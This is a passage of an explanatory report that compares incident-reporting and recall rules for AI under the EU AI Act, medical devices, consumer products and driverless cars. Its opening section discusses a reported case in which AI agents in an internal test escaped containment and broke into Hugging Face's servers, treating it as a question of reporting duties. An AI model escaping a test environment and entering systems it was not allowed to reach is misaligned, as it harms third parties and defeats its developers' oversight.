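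A faster order might not have protected anyone. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own test, so removing a product from sale would not have ended it. OpenAI could stop the test as soon as it noticed the escape, but the Commission had to learn of it first. An order would be more useful if the company refused to stop or kept running similar tests without adequate containment.

### Would the next breach be reportable?

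*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the July incident but may not require reports of future ones. Whether that is right depends largely on how the Act defines a serious incident and a general-purpose model.

The Act does not list hacking itself as a serious harm. Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, an incident must "directly or indirectly" lead to one of the same four kinds of harm that matter for high-risk systems. Nobody died in the July breach, and a platform for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. The breach could still qualify if the damage to Hugging Face's servers was serious harm to property, or if the agents exposed personal data in breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Either is plausible, but the Act does not define "serious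 harm to property". The Code's five-day deadline suggests that its drafters considered cyberattacks reportable, but a voluntary code cannot widen a legal definition.

If the agents had escaped in the same way and entered the same servers, but only read a few unimportant files, the failure of containment would have been just as worrying. There would probably have been no listed harm, though, and so no duty to report. The duty depends on what the agents happen to damage, which is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. Hennis makes a similar point about the wiki incident, in which nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and property damage was slight. If OpenAI did report that incident, it may have done more than the Act required.

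The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu therefore concludes that the reporting duty may not cover an unreleased model in an internal test, which is how it describes the models that attacked Hugging Face. Andrš (2026) argues, however, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act.

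Recital 97 of the Act gives Andrš some support. It exempts a company's own model from the obligations only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and that do not affect people's rights. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may well affect those rights. But recitals guide the interpretation of a law and cannot override its articles, and the exclusion for research is in an article. No court has yet decided between these readings.

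Bastians and Herbosch's argument is therefore stronger for future incidents than for the July one. OpenAI's decision to report in July does not settle whether they are right about that incident, since a company may report as a precaution. The Code encourages this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Commission's remedies have a similar gap, because withdrawal and recall apply to models on the market and not to a model that exists only in a developer's laboratory. To make a company change a dangerous test, the Commission would probably have to request mitigation. It can do so only after an evaluation, and only if the Act covers the model.

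### The draft regulation on AI Office proceedings

The Commission has drafted a second implementing regulation on enforcement. It would set the procedure under Articles 75c and 75d for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot from the same company that developed the underlying model. The draft does not concern the Commission's powers over models, and Regulation 2026/1755 would continue to govern evaluations of models and fines for their providers.

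The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, responded to the draft in November 2026. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports the rules on access to the Commission's file and on limitation periods, after which the Commission can no longer impose or collect a fine. However, the institute argues that the draft should treat the parties equally when setting time limits and do more to protect third parties who give the Commission information.

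Under Regulation 2026/1755, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings against a model provider agrees that the Commission may grant access to them. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted versions under confidentiality terms, although the Commission may withhold documents in exceptional cases. An employee or a small research group might hesitate to send evidence on those conditions. The AI Office has good reason to want such evidence, since outside researchers brought the RubyGems activity to light.

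## How well do reporting and recall work for medical devices?

Medical device law has a track record of several decades, unlike the AI Act. In the United States, the FDA has been able to order device recalls since 1990, and manufacturers there recall hundreds of devices a year, some of which contain AI. Researchers have also measured how promptly companies report problems.

### From a fault to a recall in the United States

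Suppose our hospital is in the United States and its triage software legally counts as a medical device. A nurse notices the misranked stroke patients, but doctors catch each mistake in time. The hospital may report this voluntarily but doesn't have to. The reporting rules, which FindLaw reproduces, require a hospital to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer alone, within ten working days.

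The manufacturer's duty is wider. Under the federal regulation *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (eCFR), it has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again, so some near misses count. The period starts when the company learns of the event from any source, including a phone call from a nurse. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that a five-day deadline generally applies only when the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

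If a patient suffers a serious injury, the hospital has ten working days to report it to the manufacturer, which then has 30 calendar days to report it to the FDA. The FDA might therefore learn of the injury about six weeks after the hospital did, without anyone breaking the law, and the software could stay in use throughout.

If the manufacturer removes or corrects the device to reduce a health risk, or to remedy a violation that may pose one, it must report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, the company does not have to wait for the agency to review its plan. The FDA then assigns the recall to one of three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, Class II means any harm is likely to be reversible or serious harm is unlikely, and Class III means harm of any kind is unlikely.

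### A recall power last used in 1992

If a manufacturer won't act, the FDA can order it to stop distributing a device immediately and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. This power comes from section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR Part 810*) sets out the procedure. Before issuing the order, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious health consequences or death, and must give the company an opportunity to consult. The regulation defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not, a much higher threshold than the "reason to consider" that obliges a European hospital to suspend an AI system.

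The recall comes later. If the company doesn't contest the order, the FDA must add a recall requirement to it within 15 working days. If the company asks for a hearing, the FDA normally holds it within ten working days of the order and decides within another 15. Five weeks can therefore pass between the order and the recall, but hospitals should already have stopped using the device by then, so the delay matters less.

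Whether hospitals stop using a device after an FDA order depends partly on the manufacturer, which is bound by the order and must pass on the instruction in writing. The regulation says only that hospitals "should" follow it. The FDA can't order a recall of devices from individual patients. It also can't order a recall from hospitals if removing the device would endanger patients more than leaving it in place, unless an equivalent replacement is immediately available.

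The FDA has used its power to order device recalls four times, against a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and not since 1992. These figures come from *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and manufacturers started all of them voluntarily. In 3,788 cases the manufacturer had found the problem itself. In 145 cases it acted after the FDA told it of a violation, and in one case after a formal FDA request.

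The word "voluntary" is a little misleading, because the FDA counts an action as a recall only if the product violates the law and the agency would otherwise take legal action, such as seizing it. A company that expects to lose a legal case has good reason to recall the device first, so the FDA's powers can have an effect even when it doesn't use them. However, FDA officials told GAO that the mandatory process takes a lot of time and staff, and a company that knows this might expect the agency to avoid it. The number of orders is consistent both with companies acting before they are forced to and with the agency avoiding the process.

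Two of GAO's cases suggest that companies can be slow to recall devices. In November 2022, the FDA sent a manufacturer a warning letter asking it to remove unapproved diagnostic devices from the market. The company started a recall nine months later, after a formal request. In 2023, an FDA inspector found that a blanket for warming hypothermia patients had burned some of them, and that the manufacturer had not reported the burns. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began nine months later, in December.

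### Shorter deadlines in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers less time to report than American rules do, and the AI Act's deadlines follow a similar pattern. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five jurisdictions, shows that the American limit is the outlier. Manufacturers must report a device-related death within 24 hours in China, ten days in Canada and generally 15 days in Japan.

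| Rule for manufacturers and authorities | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Report a death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Report another serious incident | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 for an unexpected serious decline in health |
| Report an urgent threat | 5 working days, if the company must act to prevent substantial harm | 2 days, for a serious public health threat |
| Report a safety correction or recall | Within 10 working days of starting it | Before starting it, except in urgent cases |
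| Respond to a dangerous device | The FDA may order a stop | The national authority must require action |

Article 88 of the regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the rise could significantly change the balance of the device's benefits and risks. These reports could give an earlier warning. Under Article 89, the manufacturer must investigate each serious incident without delay, and the national authority evaluates the risk.

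European authorities have less discretion than the FDA over whether to act. Article 94 requires them to evaluate a device if they have reason to believe it may present an unacceptable risk. If they find such a risk, they must order the company under Article 95 to correct, restrict, withdraw or recall the device within a set period. If the company doesn't, the authority must impose measures itself, and other member states have two months to object. Article 97 covers devices that break the rules without presenting an unacceptable risk. Unlike Article 79 of the AI Act, Article 95 does not require a separate finding that the company broke a rule, so an authority can act against a dangerous device even if its paperwork and design comply with the rules. As under the AI Act, though, the authority must evaluate the device first and can accept a correction.

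### Late and undated reports

Shorter deadlines help only if companies keep to them. In a study published in *The BMJ* in March 2025, Everhart and colleagues examined whether manufacturers meet US deadlines. They took 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events, between September 2019 and December 2022. For each, they compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, summarizes the results.

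| Time between the company's awareness and the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The publisher's headline figure of 1.2 million late reports includes undated reports, some of which may have been on time. The share of late reports is therefore between 14% and 29%, if the manufacturers' dates are right. Manufacturers supply those dates themselves, and one that misstated when it learned of an event could make a late report appear on time.

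About two-thirds of the reports known to be late arrived more than 180 days after the company learned of the event, at least five months past the American 30-day deadline. Shortening that deadline to 15 days, as in Europe, would do little to prevent such long delays. Reports were late more often for the highest-risk devices (22.4% of reports with valid dates) than for the lowest-risk ones (6.9%). Manufacturers reported 1,004 deaths late, about 7% of the deaths in the sample.

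Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so most companies can evidently meet the deadline. Many of the devices with large numbers of late reports were important ones, such as infusion pumps and glucose monitors. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the researchers recommended that the FDA send warning letters to late reporters and then take enforcement action. The study could not establish why companies reported late or whether the delays hurt anyone.

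### The Philips breathing machines

The best-known failure of device reporting involved Philips machines that push air into the lungs of people with sleep apnea and other breathing problems. The machines contained foam to reduce noise, and the foam could break down.

- In 2010, complaints about particles in the machines began to reach Philips.
- Between 2011 and April 2021, by the FDA's count, Philips filed only 30 reports linked to the foam. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that the company had received thousands more complaints before the recall without notifying the agency.
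- In June 2021, Philips began a recall that eventually covered more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators.
- In March 2022, the FDA ordered Philips to do more to notify patients. It used a separate notification power, and the recall remained voluntary.
- In 2024, the affected sleep apnea machine left the US market, and a court order in April restricted the company's production and sales. The FDA had by then received more than 500 reports of deaths since 2021.

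A report of a death does not establish that the machine caused it, and many users were already ill. Still, about 11 years passed between the first complaints and the recall. FDA staff could not have found the pattern in MAUDE because most of the complaints were not in it. The company decided both whether to report and whether to recall, so its failure blocked both ways of taking the machines out of use.

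A legal duty to suspend might not have solved this, since Philips would also have decided whether that duty had been triggered. A well-informed hospital could have stopped using its own machines, but most people with sleep apnea use theirs at home. Some patients also depended on a ventilator to breathe and couldn't switch it off. The FDA's limits on mandatory recalls address this sort of case.

### Why millions of reports gave little early warning

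The FDA receives more reports than its staff could easily examine. Officials told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million a year, or roughly 5,500 to 11,000 a day. Its MAUDE database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so fifty reports might come from a thousand uses of a dangerous device or from ten million uses of a safe one whose manufacturer reports diligently.

The law firm Epstein Becker Green examined whether a rise in reports could warn of a coming recall. It studied about 2,600 recalls from 2019 to 2021, counting the reports on each device for a year before and a year after its recall began. The average number of reports rose a little about three months before the recall, then fell again. It rose further about five months after the recall and peaked almost a year after it. About 800 of the recalls had no reports in either year.

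Customers may report more problems after a recall because the notice tells them what to look for, so the later peaks don't prove that the recalls failed. The analysis also matched reports to recalls by the device's authorization number, not by the defect, so some of the reports may have concerned unrelated faults. The Philips recall falls within the period, and a few recalls of that size could shape the whole curve. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that rising reports usually lead to a recall.

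Companies also need time to decide on a recall. Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* describes a study of 4,271 recalls of medical products between 2002 and 2013. Companies with women on their boards announced high-severity recalls 28 days (35%) sooner than companies with all-male boards. This implies that companies with all-male boards took about 80 days, which is only part of intervention time. The companies may have differed in other ways, so the study doesn't establish that the directors' sex caused the difference.

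One of GAO's cases, a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway, shows how long it can take to get from the first complaints to an instruction to stop using a device. The manufacturer's complaints dated back to March 2020. In 2022, the FDA evaluated the reports it had received and warned health care providers, and two days later the manufacturer sent its customers a safety notice with updated advice. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class that September. But the manufacturer did not tell customers to remove the tubes and stop using them until July 2024, after 77 complaints that included brain injuries and deaths. Reporting worked in that the FDA noticed the problem and the company responded quickly, but the response left the tubes in use for about two more years.

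Critics of the system want regulators to rely less on manufacturers, which file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). CEPR, a think tank, argues that reporting controlled by manufacturers severely undercounts harm. An editorial published with the BMJ study calls for active surveillance, in which researchers search routine health records for signs of device problems. For our triage software, they could compare its rankings with patients' final diagnoses across many hospitals, and might find the missed strokes even if no nurse had noticed a pattern and no company had filed a report.

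### What voluntary recalls do well

A company can start a voluntary recall on the day it decides to, without a hearing or a finding that serious harm is more likely than not. Class II recalls, which made up 88% of the total in GAO's data, involve reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm. The FDA could hardly have ordered these 3,468 recalls under section 518(e), which requires a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. A system that relied on mandatory orders would not have produced most of them unless lawmakers had also lowered that threshold.

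Manufacturers also know things about their products that no report contains. The 800 or so recalls without any reports in Epstein Becker Green's sample may have begun with customer complaints too minor to report, or with the company's own quality checks. An authority that waited for incident reports probably could not have acted in those cases. However, the figures leave out recalls that companies should have started but didn't, because nobody can count them.

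The company also chooses what a voluntary recall involves. The FDA can recommend changes to the company's plan, but agency officials say it can't legally require them unless it uses the mandatory process. In one case described to GAO, a manufacturer wanted to change a device's instructions, but the FDA wanted the device removed. The manufacturer agreed to remove it after emails and several conference calls. In other cases, the FDA wanted companies to contact patients directly, but the companies thought it was enough to tell the patients' doctors.

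After a recall starts, the FDA often doesn't check whether it is working. Officials said they have too few staff, so they frequently skip reviewing companies' progress reports and checking in person whether hospitals have followed the instructions. Without these checks, the FDA has to rely on what the company says. The agency tried to add four people to its recall team, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 prevented it. For the most serious class of recalls, the FDA took an average of 263 working days to formally agree that a recall was complete after the company said it was. That delay is mostly administrative, and people may have been safe long before it ended.

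The agency now alerts the public to some recalls sooner, which could shorten patients' exposure to faulty devices. It used to wait until it had classified a recall, which took 32 working days on average in 2024 for the most serious class. In November 2024, it began publishing early alerts about some potentially high-risk recalls, including one alert three working days after the recall began. It expanded the program in September 2025, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

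### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found that 60 devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, in 109 events. Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require the manufacturer to test the device on people beforehand.

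Of the 182 events, 43% occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the rate that earlier research found for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues suggest that the clearance process may overlook early failures. Early recalls could also mean that companies found and acted on faults in their AI products quickly. The study can't separate these explanations because it measured time from clearance rather than from the first sign of a fault. It also counted a recall that covered several devices once for each device, and it left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

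Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The researchers suggest that investors may press such companies to launch early, but the companies' devices may simply have more users who could find a fault.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices until August 2024 and counted 43 with recalls, half of them within 458 days of authorization. It then searched for each device in MAUDE and in published safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries, and found no mention of 22 of the 43 recalled devices in either source.

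Recalls were more common among devices with a safety signal. Companies had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, compared with 2.7% of those that appeared in neither. These numbers are small, and the search relied on product and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some reports. The comparison also does not show whether the reports came before the recalls. European safety notices describe corrective action that a company has already decided to take, so they may accompany a recall more often than they precede one.

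Ren and colleagues found weaker evidence than Lee and colleagues that clinical testing prevents recalls. Devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, but the plausible range included no difference. Testing would still not remove the need for recalls. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported on a study of high-risk devices that had gone through a pivotal study before approval. These devices had a recall rate of 35.2% by July 2025.

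Existing reports on AI devices are often of little use. Babic and colleagues linked 823 devices to just 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023, most of them about two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The event date was missing from 32% of these reports, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general. None of the AI device reports gave the event's location. Two recorded a death, but there was no indication in either case that the device had caused it.

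The reporting categories also fit AI badly. FDA reports classify an event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, which suits a cracked valve or a dead battery. Babic and colleagues note that an AI system can fail because its patients differ from those in its training data, or because the patient population has changed over time. Our triage software might work well in the city where its developers trained it but miss strokes in a rural hospital with older patients. Each missed stroke would look like an ordinary misjudgment, and if the report left out the location, its readers would lack the one detail that could explain the error.

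## How well do reporting and recall work for consumer products?

A hospital has staff who may notice a faulty device, but a treadmill owner usually knows only about their own accident. The manufacturer receives complaints from many homes, so it is often the first to see a pattern. American law requires the manufacturer to report the danger at once but leaves most recalls to negotiation. EU law requires the manufacturer to correct the product and notify the authorities at the same time.

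### The American duty to report within 24 hours

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household goods under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972. Section 15 of the act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to "immediately inform" the commission if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The CPSC interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

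This deadline is much shorter than the 30 days for medical devices, and the duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. But the company first judges for itself whether its information supports the conclusion that a product is dangerous. If it treats every complaint as the customer's mistake, it may never accept that the 24 hours have started.

Section 15(b) doesn't require the company to stop selling the product. Other provisions ban the sale of products that breach a mandatory safety rule or that a company has already recalled.

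### Voluntary recalls and contested orders

Companies can recall a product quickly through CPSC's *Fast Track Recall Program*. They must immediately stop selling and distributing the product, and offer consumers a refund, repair or replacement. In return, CPSC staff don't make a preliminary finding that the product has a hazardous defect. Injured customers might cite such a finding in court. According to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*, the company must be ready to carry out its plan within 20 working days. Owners may therefore keep using the product for another four weeks after sales stop before they hear of the recall.

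If a company refuses to cooperate, the commission can order it to stop distributing the product and notify the public, or to repair, replace or refund the product. The commission normally has to offer a formal hearing first, and the act sets no deadline for finishing one. It can move faster by going to court.

| Route | What the commission needs | What it can achieve before a hearing ends |
|---|---|---|
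| Order under section 15(c) or (d) | A finding of a substantial hazard, after the chance of a hearing | Nothing |
| Preliminary injunction under section 15(g) | A pending section 15(d) case, reason to believe there is a substantial hazard, and a judge's approval | A halt to distribution, for up to 30 days at a time |
| Lawsuit under section 12 | An imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury | A court-ordered recall or seizure, or the commission's own order |

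Section 12 gives the commission its strongest emergency power. After notifying the manufacturer and filing a lawsuit, the commission can issue its own order to stop distribution without a hearing. It must rescind that order if the court decides the danger isn't imminent. An injunction under section 15(g) is weaker, because it stops new deliveries but leaves products in people's homes.

### Limits on naming a company

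The commission can also warn the public, but section 6(b) of the U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* slows this down. Before publishing information that identifies a manufacturer, the commission must normally give the company at least 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. If the company disputes a document's accuracy, the commission must give it at least five days' notice before releasing the document, and the company can ask a court to block the release.

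A company's own section 15(b) report has extra protection from publication. The commission can generally publish it only if the company consents, or if the commission has started a case or accepted a settlement. The commission can also publish it if it finds that public health and safety requires this, has filed a section 12 lawsuit, or has reasonable cause to believe that the product breaks a safety rule.

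Reports from consumers are exempt from these limits. The commission normally sends them to the manufacturer within five working days and posts them in a public database within another ten. A parent could therefore read one neighbor's complaint about a treadmill after three weeks, while a hundred similar complaints that the manufacturer had reported stayed confidential.

### Peloton's Tread+ treadmill

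Peloton's Tread+ treadmill could pull children, pets and objects under its rear. The company began receiving reports of this in December 2018, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). On 3 March 2021, a six-year-old child died after being pulled under a Tread+ (date from the trade news article *Peloton to Pay $19M for Recall Failures*). Peloton notified CPSC that month, when it already had more than 150 reports, including reports of 13 injuries and the death.

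On 17 April, the commission urged owners with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill. Peloton opposed the warning, so the commission relied on the exception for public health and safety. As section 6(b) requires, the warning included a summary of the company's response, which is reproduced in CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021). Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and insisted that the treadmill was safe if owners followed the instructions.

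Peloton recalled about 125,000 treadmills on 5 May, 18 days after the warning. The commission's acting chairman described "weeks of intense negotiation", and Peloton's chief executive apologized for the company's initial response to the request for a recall (CPSC (2021)).

The recall came about 29 months after the first reports, and Peloton did not notify the commission for roughly the first 27. If it had reported in early 2019 and the later steps had taken as long as they did in 2021, the recall would have come well before the child's death. The commission might have acted more slowly on a handful of early reports, but it was not given the chance to assess them.

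The recall also left some treadmills in use, because owners could choose either a full refund or having Peloton move the machine to a room that children and pets couldn't enter. Peloton also planned a software update that would lock the treadmill after each use and require a four-digit code to restart it. The lock wouldn't prevent incidents while someone was running, and the commission had said in April that at least one incident was believed to have happened while a parent was doing so. Families who kept the treadmill therefore still had to keep children and pets out of the room.

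In January 2023, the commission announced that Peloton had agreed to pay a civil penalty of $19,065,000. *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, divides this into $16.025 million, the legal maximum, for late reporting and $3.04 million for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall. The late-reporting penalty comes to about $128 per recalled treadmill, each of which had sold for about $4,295. Refunding one treadmill in twenty would have cost more than this penalty, so a company that considered only these two costs could save money by delaying a recall.

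### Other slow recalls

The commission announced a similar penalty in August 2026. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) says that the company received at least 874 reports of Horizon treadmills unexpectedly stopping or changing speed, including 71 reports of injuries. The company changed its production twice in 2021 to reduce the hazard but did not immediately tell the commission. These changes could at best protect new buyers, so existing owners still needed a warning or a recall.

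Reports can also reach the commission early without leading to a quick recall. Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home* (2024), a consumer advocacy report, describes a woman whose PowerXL juicer threw a piece of metal into her stomach in May 2021. She reported it to the commission within days, but the manufacturer did not recall the 469,000 juicers sold in the United States until two years later. In all, 261 people complained about the juicer, and 47 of the complaints involved injuries.

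| Product | Early reports | Recall | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peloton Tread+ | December 2018 | 5 May 2021 | About 29 months |
| Horizon T101-05 treadmill | March 2018 | 27 October 2022 | About 55 months |
| PowerXL juicer | May 2021 | 1 June 2023 | About 24 months |

These cases attracted attention because they went badly, so they don't represent the average recall. Still, as with medical devices, a short deadline achieves little if companies miss it by years or nobody acts on the reports that arrive. GAO found in an earlier audit that the commission did not follow its own procedures for deciding which new cases were riskiest and should get staff time first.

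### The Amazon case

A company that contests an order can delay it for years. In July 2021, the commission authorized a complaint against Amazon over faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. Other companies sold these products on Amazon's website, and Amazon stored and delivered them.

The parties disputed whether this made Amazon a "distributor" with a duty to recall them. According to CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*, an administrative law judge, who hears cases within a government agency, ruled that it did. Both sides appealed to the commissioners, who unanimously held Amazon responsible for more than 400,000 products in July 2024 (CPSC). A further order followed in January 2025.

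Amazon challenged the decision in federal court in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues Consumer Product Safety Commission Over Recall Order* (2025). The commission put its final order on hold. In March 2026, more than four and a half years after the commission's complaint, the two sides were still discussing a settlement, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026).

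Amazon told Consumer Reports that the products had already been recalled and refunded, so the delay may have done little harm. A routine dispute over a faulty product might also take less time, because this case raised a new legal question. But the commission took three years to reach its decision, before any court reviewed it. If Amazon had kept selling the products and the commission had not obtained an injunction, customers could have bought them during those three years.

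### The commission's reduced leadership

The commission also needs people to use its powers. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed three of its five commissioners. In July, the Supreme Court allowed the dismissals to take effect while the lawsuit over them continued, and by the end of August only one commissioner remained.

The law that protects commissioners from dismissal is also at issue in the Amazon case. According to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon Repeats View that Anti-Firing Restriction Negates CPSC Actions* (2025), Amazon and the government agree that the law is unconstitutional. Amazon argues that the court should therefore cancel the commission's order, but the Justice Department argues that the commission's regulatory powers remain valid.

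The penalty against Johnson Health Tech shows that enforcement continued in 2026, but the company agreed to it. A contested recall requires lawyers, technical experts and a hearing, as well as commissioners to decide any appeal. A weakened commission would probably struggle most with companies that refuse to cooperate, and other companies would then have less reason to settle.

### The European duty to act at once

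Since December 2024, manufacturers of consumer products in the EU have had to follow the General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under Article 9, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem, inform consumers and notify the authorities. A product counts as dangerous if it poses more than the minimum acceptable risk for its use. The manufacturer must act even if there has been no accident, hearing or official order.

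This comes close to a duty to suspend, but the regulation requires a withdrawal or recall only "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) list stopping sales as a possible corrective measure, along with milder ones such as adding warnings to the product. A company in Peloton's position could still argue that its safety instructions were enough.

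Importers and distributors have duties too. If the manufacturer fails to correct a dangerous product, the importer must do so. One company's silence therefore need not block the whole response, the way Philips's silence about its breathing machines did. But an importer can act only on what it knows, and consumers may send most of their complaints to the manufacturer.

The regulation separately requires manufacturers to report "without undue delay" any accident that causes death or serious harm to health. It doesn't set a fixed deadline, whereas the American commission requires reports within 24 hours.

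### How Safety Gate spreads a warning

Companies notify authorities through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway. Each authority sees only the notices sent to its own country, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025). The authorities then assess the product using the same general powers under Regulation 2019/1020 that they have for AI systems.

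If the product presents a serious risk, the national authority must enter any corrective measure in Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system, within four working days. The European Commission has another four working days to check the notice and send it to the other member states. A warning can therefore take eight working days to reach them after the measure is taken. The regulation sets no deadline for the assessment that precedes the measure, a weakness it shares with Article 79 of the AI Act.

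Once one country's authority has decided that a product is dangerous, authorities in the other countries must presume it is. Online marketplaces have two working days to comply with an order to remove a listing or add a warning. They must also directly notify customers who bought a recalled product through their site. Because the regulation spells out these duties, a European authority could order a marketplace to remove a dangerous hairdryer without first spending years establishing that the marketplace was a distributor.

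Countries issued 4,671 Safety Gate alerts in 2025, 13% more than in 2024 and the most since the system began in 2003, according to the European Commission (*Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). They also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, up 35%, so authorities evidently use one another's warnings. But the increase in alerts could reflect more inspections, more dangerous products or both, and the totals don't show how long people used the products before the alerts.

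### Few owners respond to recalls

A recall protects owners only if they hear about it and act on it. During a recall, companies must report each month to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) on how many people have taken part, according to the CPSC's *Recall Checklist*. At a workshop in 2017, the commission's staff estimated that recalls corrected about 65% of affected products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands.

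The figure for consumers understates how well recalls protect people, because someone who throws away a cheap toy may not bother to claim a refund. Even so, the gap between the two figures is a strong reason to stop sales early, since a company can collect unsold products from a warehouse much more easily than sold ones from people's homes.

The European regulation tries to get more consumers to respond to recalls. Companies must contact every affected customer they can identify, tell them to stop using the product immediately, and normally offer them a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. Recall notices must avoid words that play down the danger, such as "voluntary" and "precautionary". The American announcement of the Peloton recall used "voluntary". It is too early to tell whether these European rules raise response rates.

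### Do these laws cover software and AI?

Software could avoid much of this problem, because a company can update an online product or switch it off for every user at once. But the company has a duty under consumer product law only if that law covers the software.

The EU regulation applies to "any item" that consumers are likely to use, and safety assessments must consider a product's ability to learn and change. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the regulation as covering apps, chatbots and low-risk AI products, and risks to mental health such as anxiety and depression. If the developer of a companion chatbot discovered that an update was making lonely users severely anxious, then on the Commission's interpretation the developer would have to correct the chatbot immediately, warn users and notify the authorities, even if the AI Act didn't classify the chatbot as high-risk.

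Courts may not accept this interpretation. The guidelines aren't binding, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the inclusion of pure software questionable given the legislative process. The regulation also only fills gaps left by other EU safety laws. It would not cover our hospital's triage system, because that is a professional tool that consumers are unlikely to use.

The American act defines a consumer product as an article, or a component of one, for consumers to use at home, at school or in recreation. Software inside a treadmill falls within that definition, so a company would have to report a program that made the belt accelerate dangerously. A chatbot that people use through a website fits the definition poorly. Its developer probably has no duty to report dangerous behavior to the commission, and the commission probably couldn't order the chatbot offline.

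## What happened when regulators could both demand crash reports and stop driverless cars?

Driverless taxis in California are among the few AI systems whose operators must report incidents and which regulators can suspend immediately. The federal government collects the crash reports, and California can take the cars off the road. The state has used this power against Cruise and Waymo, among others. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, lost access to the state's freeways in November 2026. Waymo has also recalled its fleet several times since 2024, and in most of those recalls the cars kept carrying passengers.

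### Crash reports, recalls and permits

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. NHTSA said its earlier sources of timely crash notifications were "limited and generally inconsistent". The order gave 108 companies 24 hours to report certain crashes, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech.

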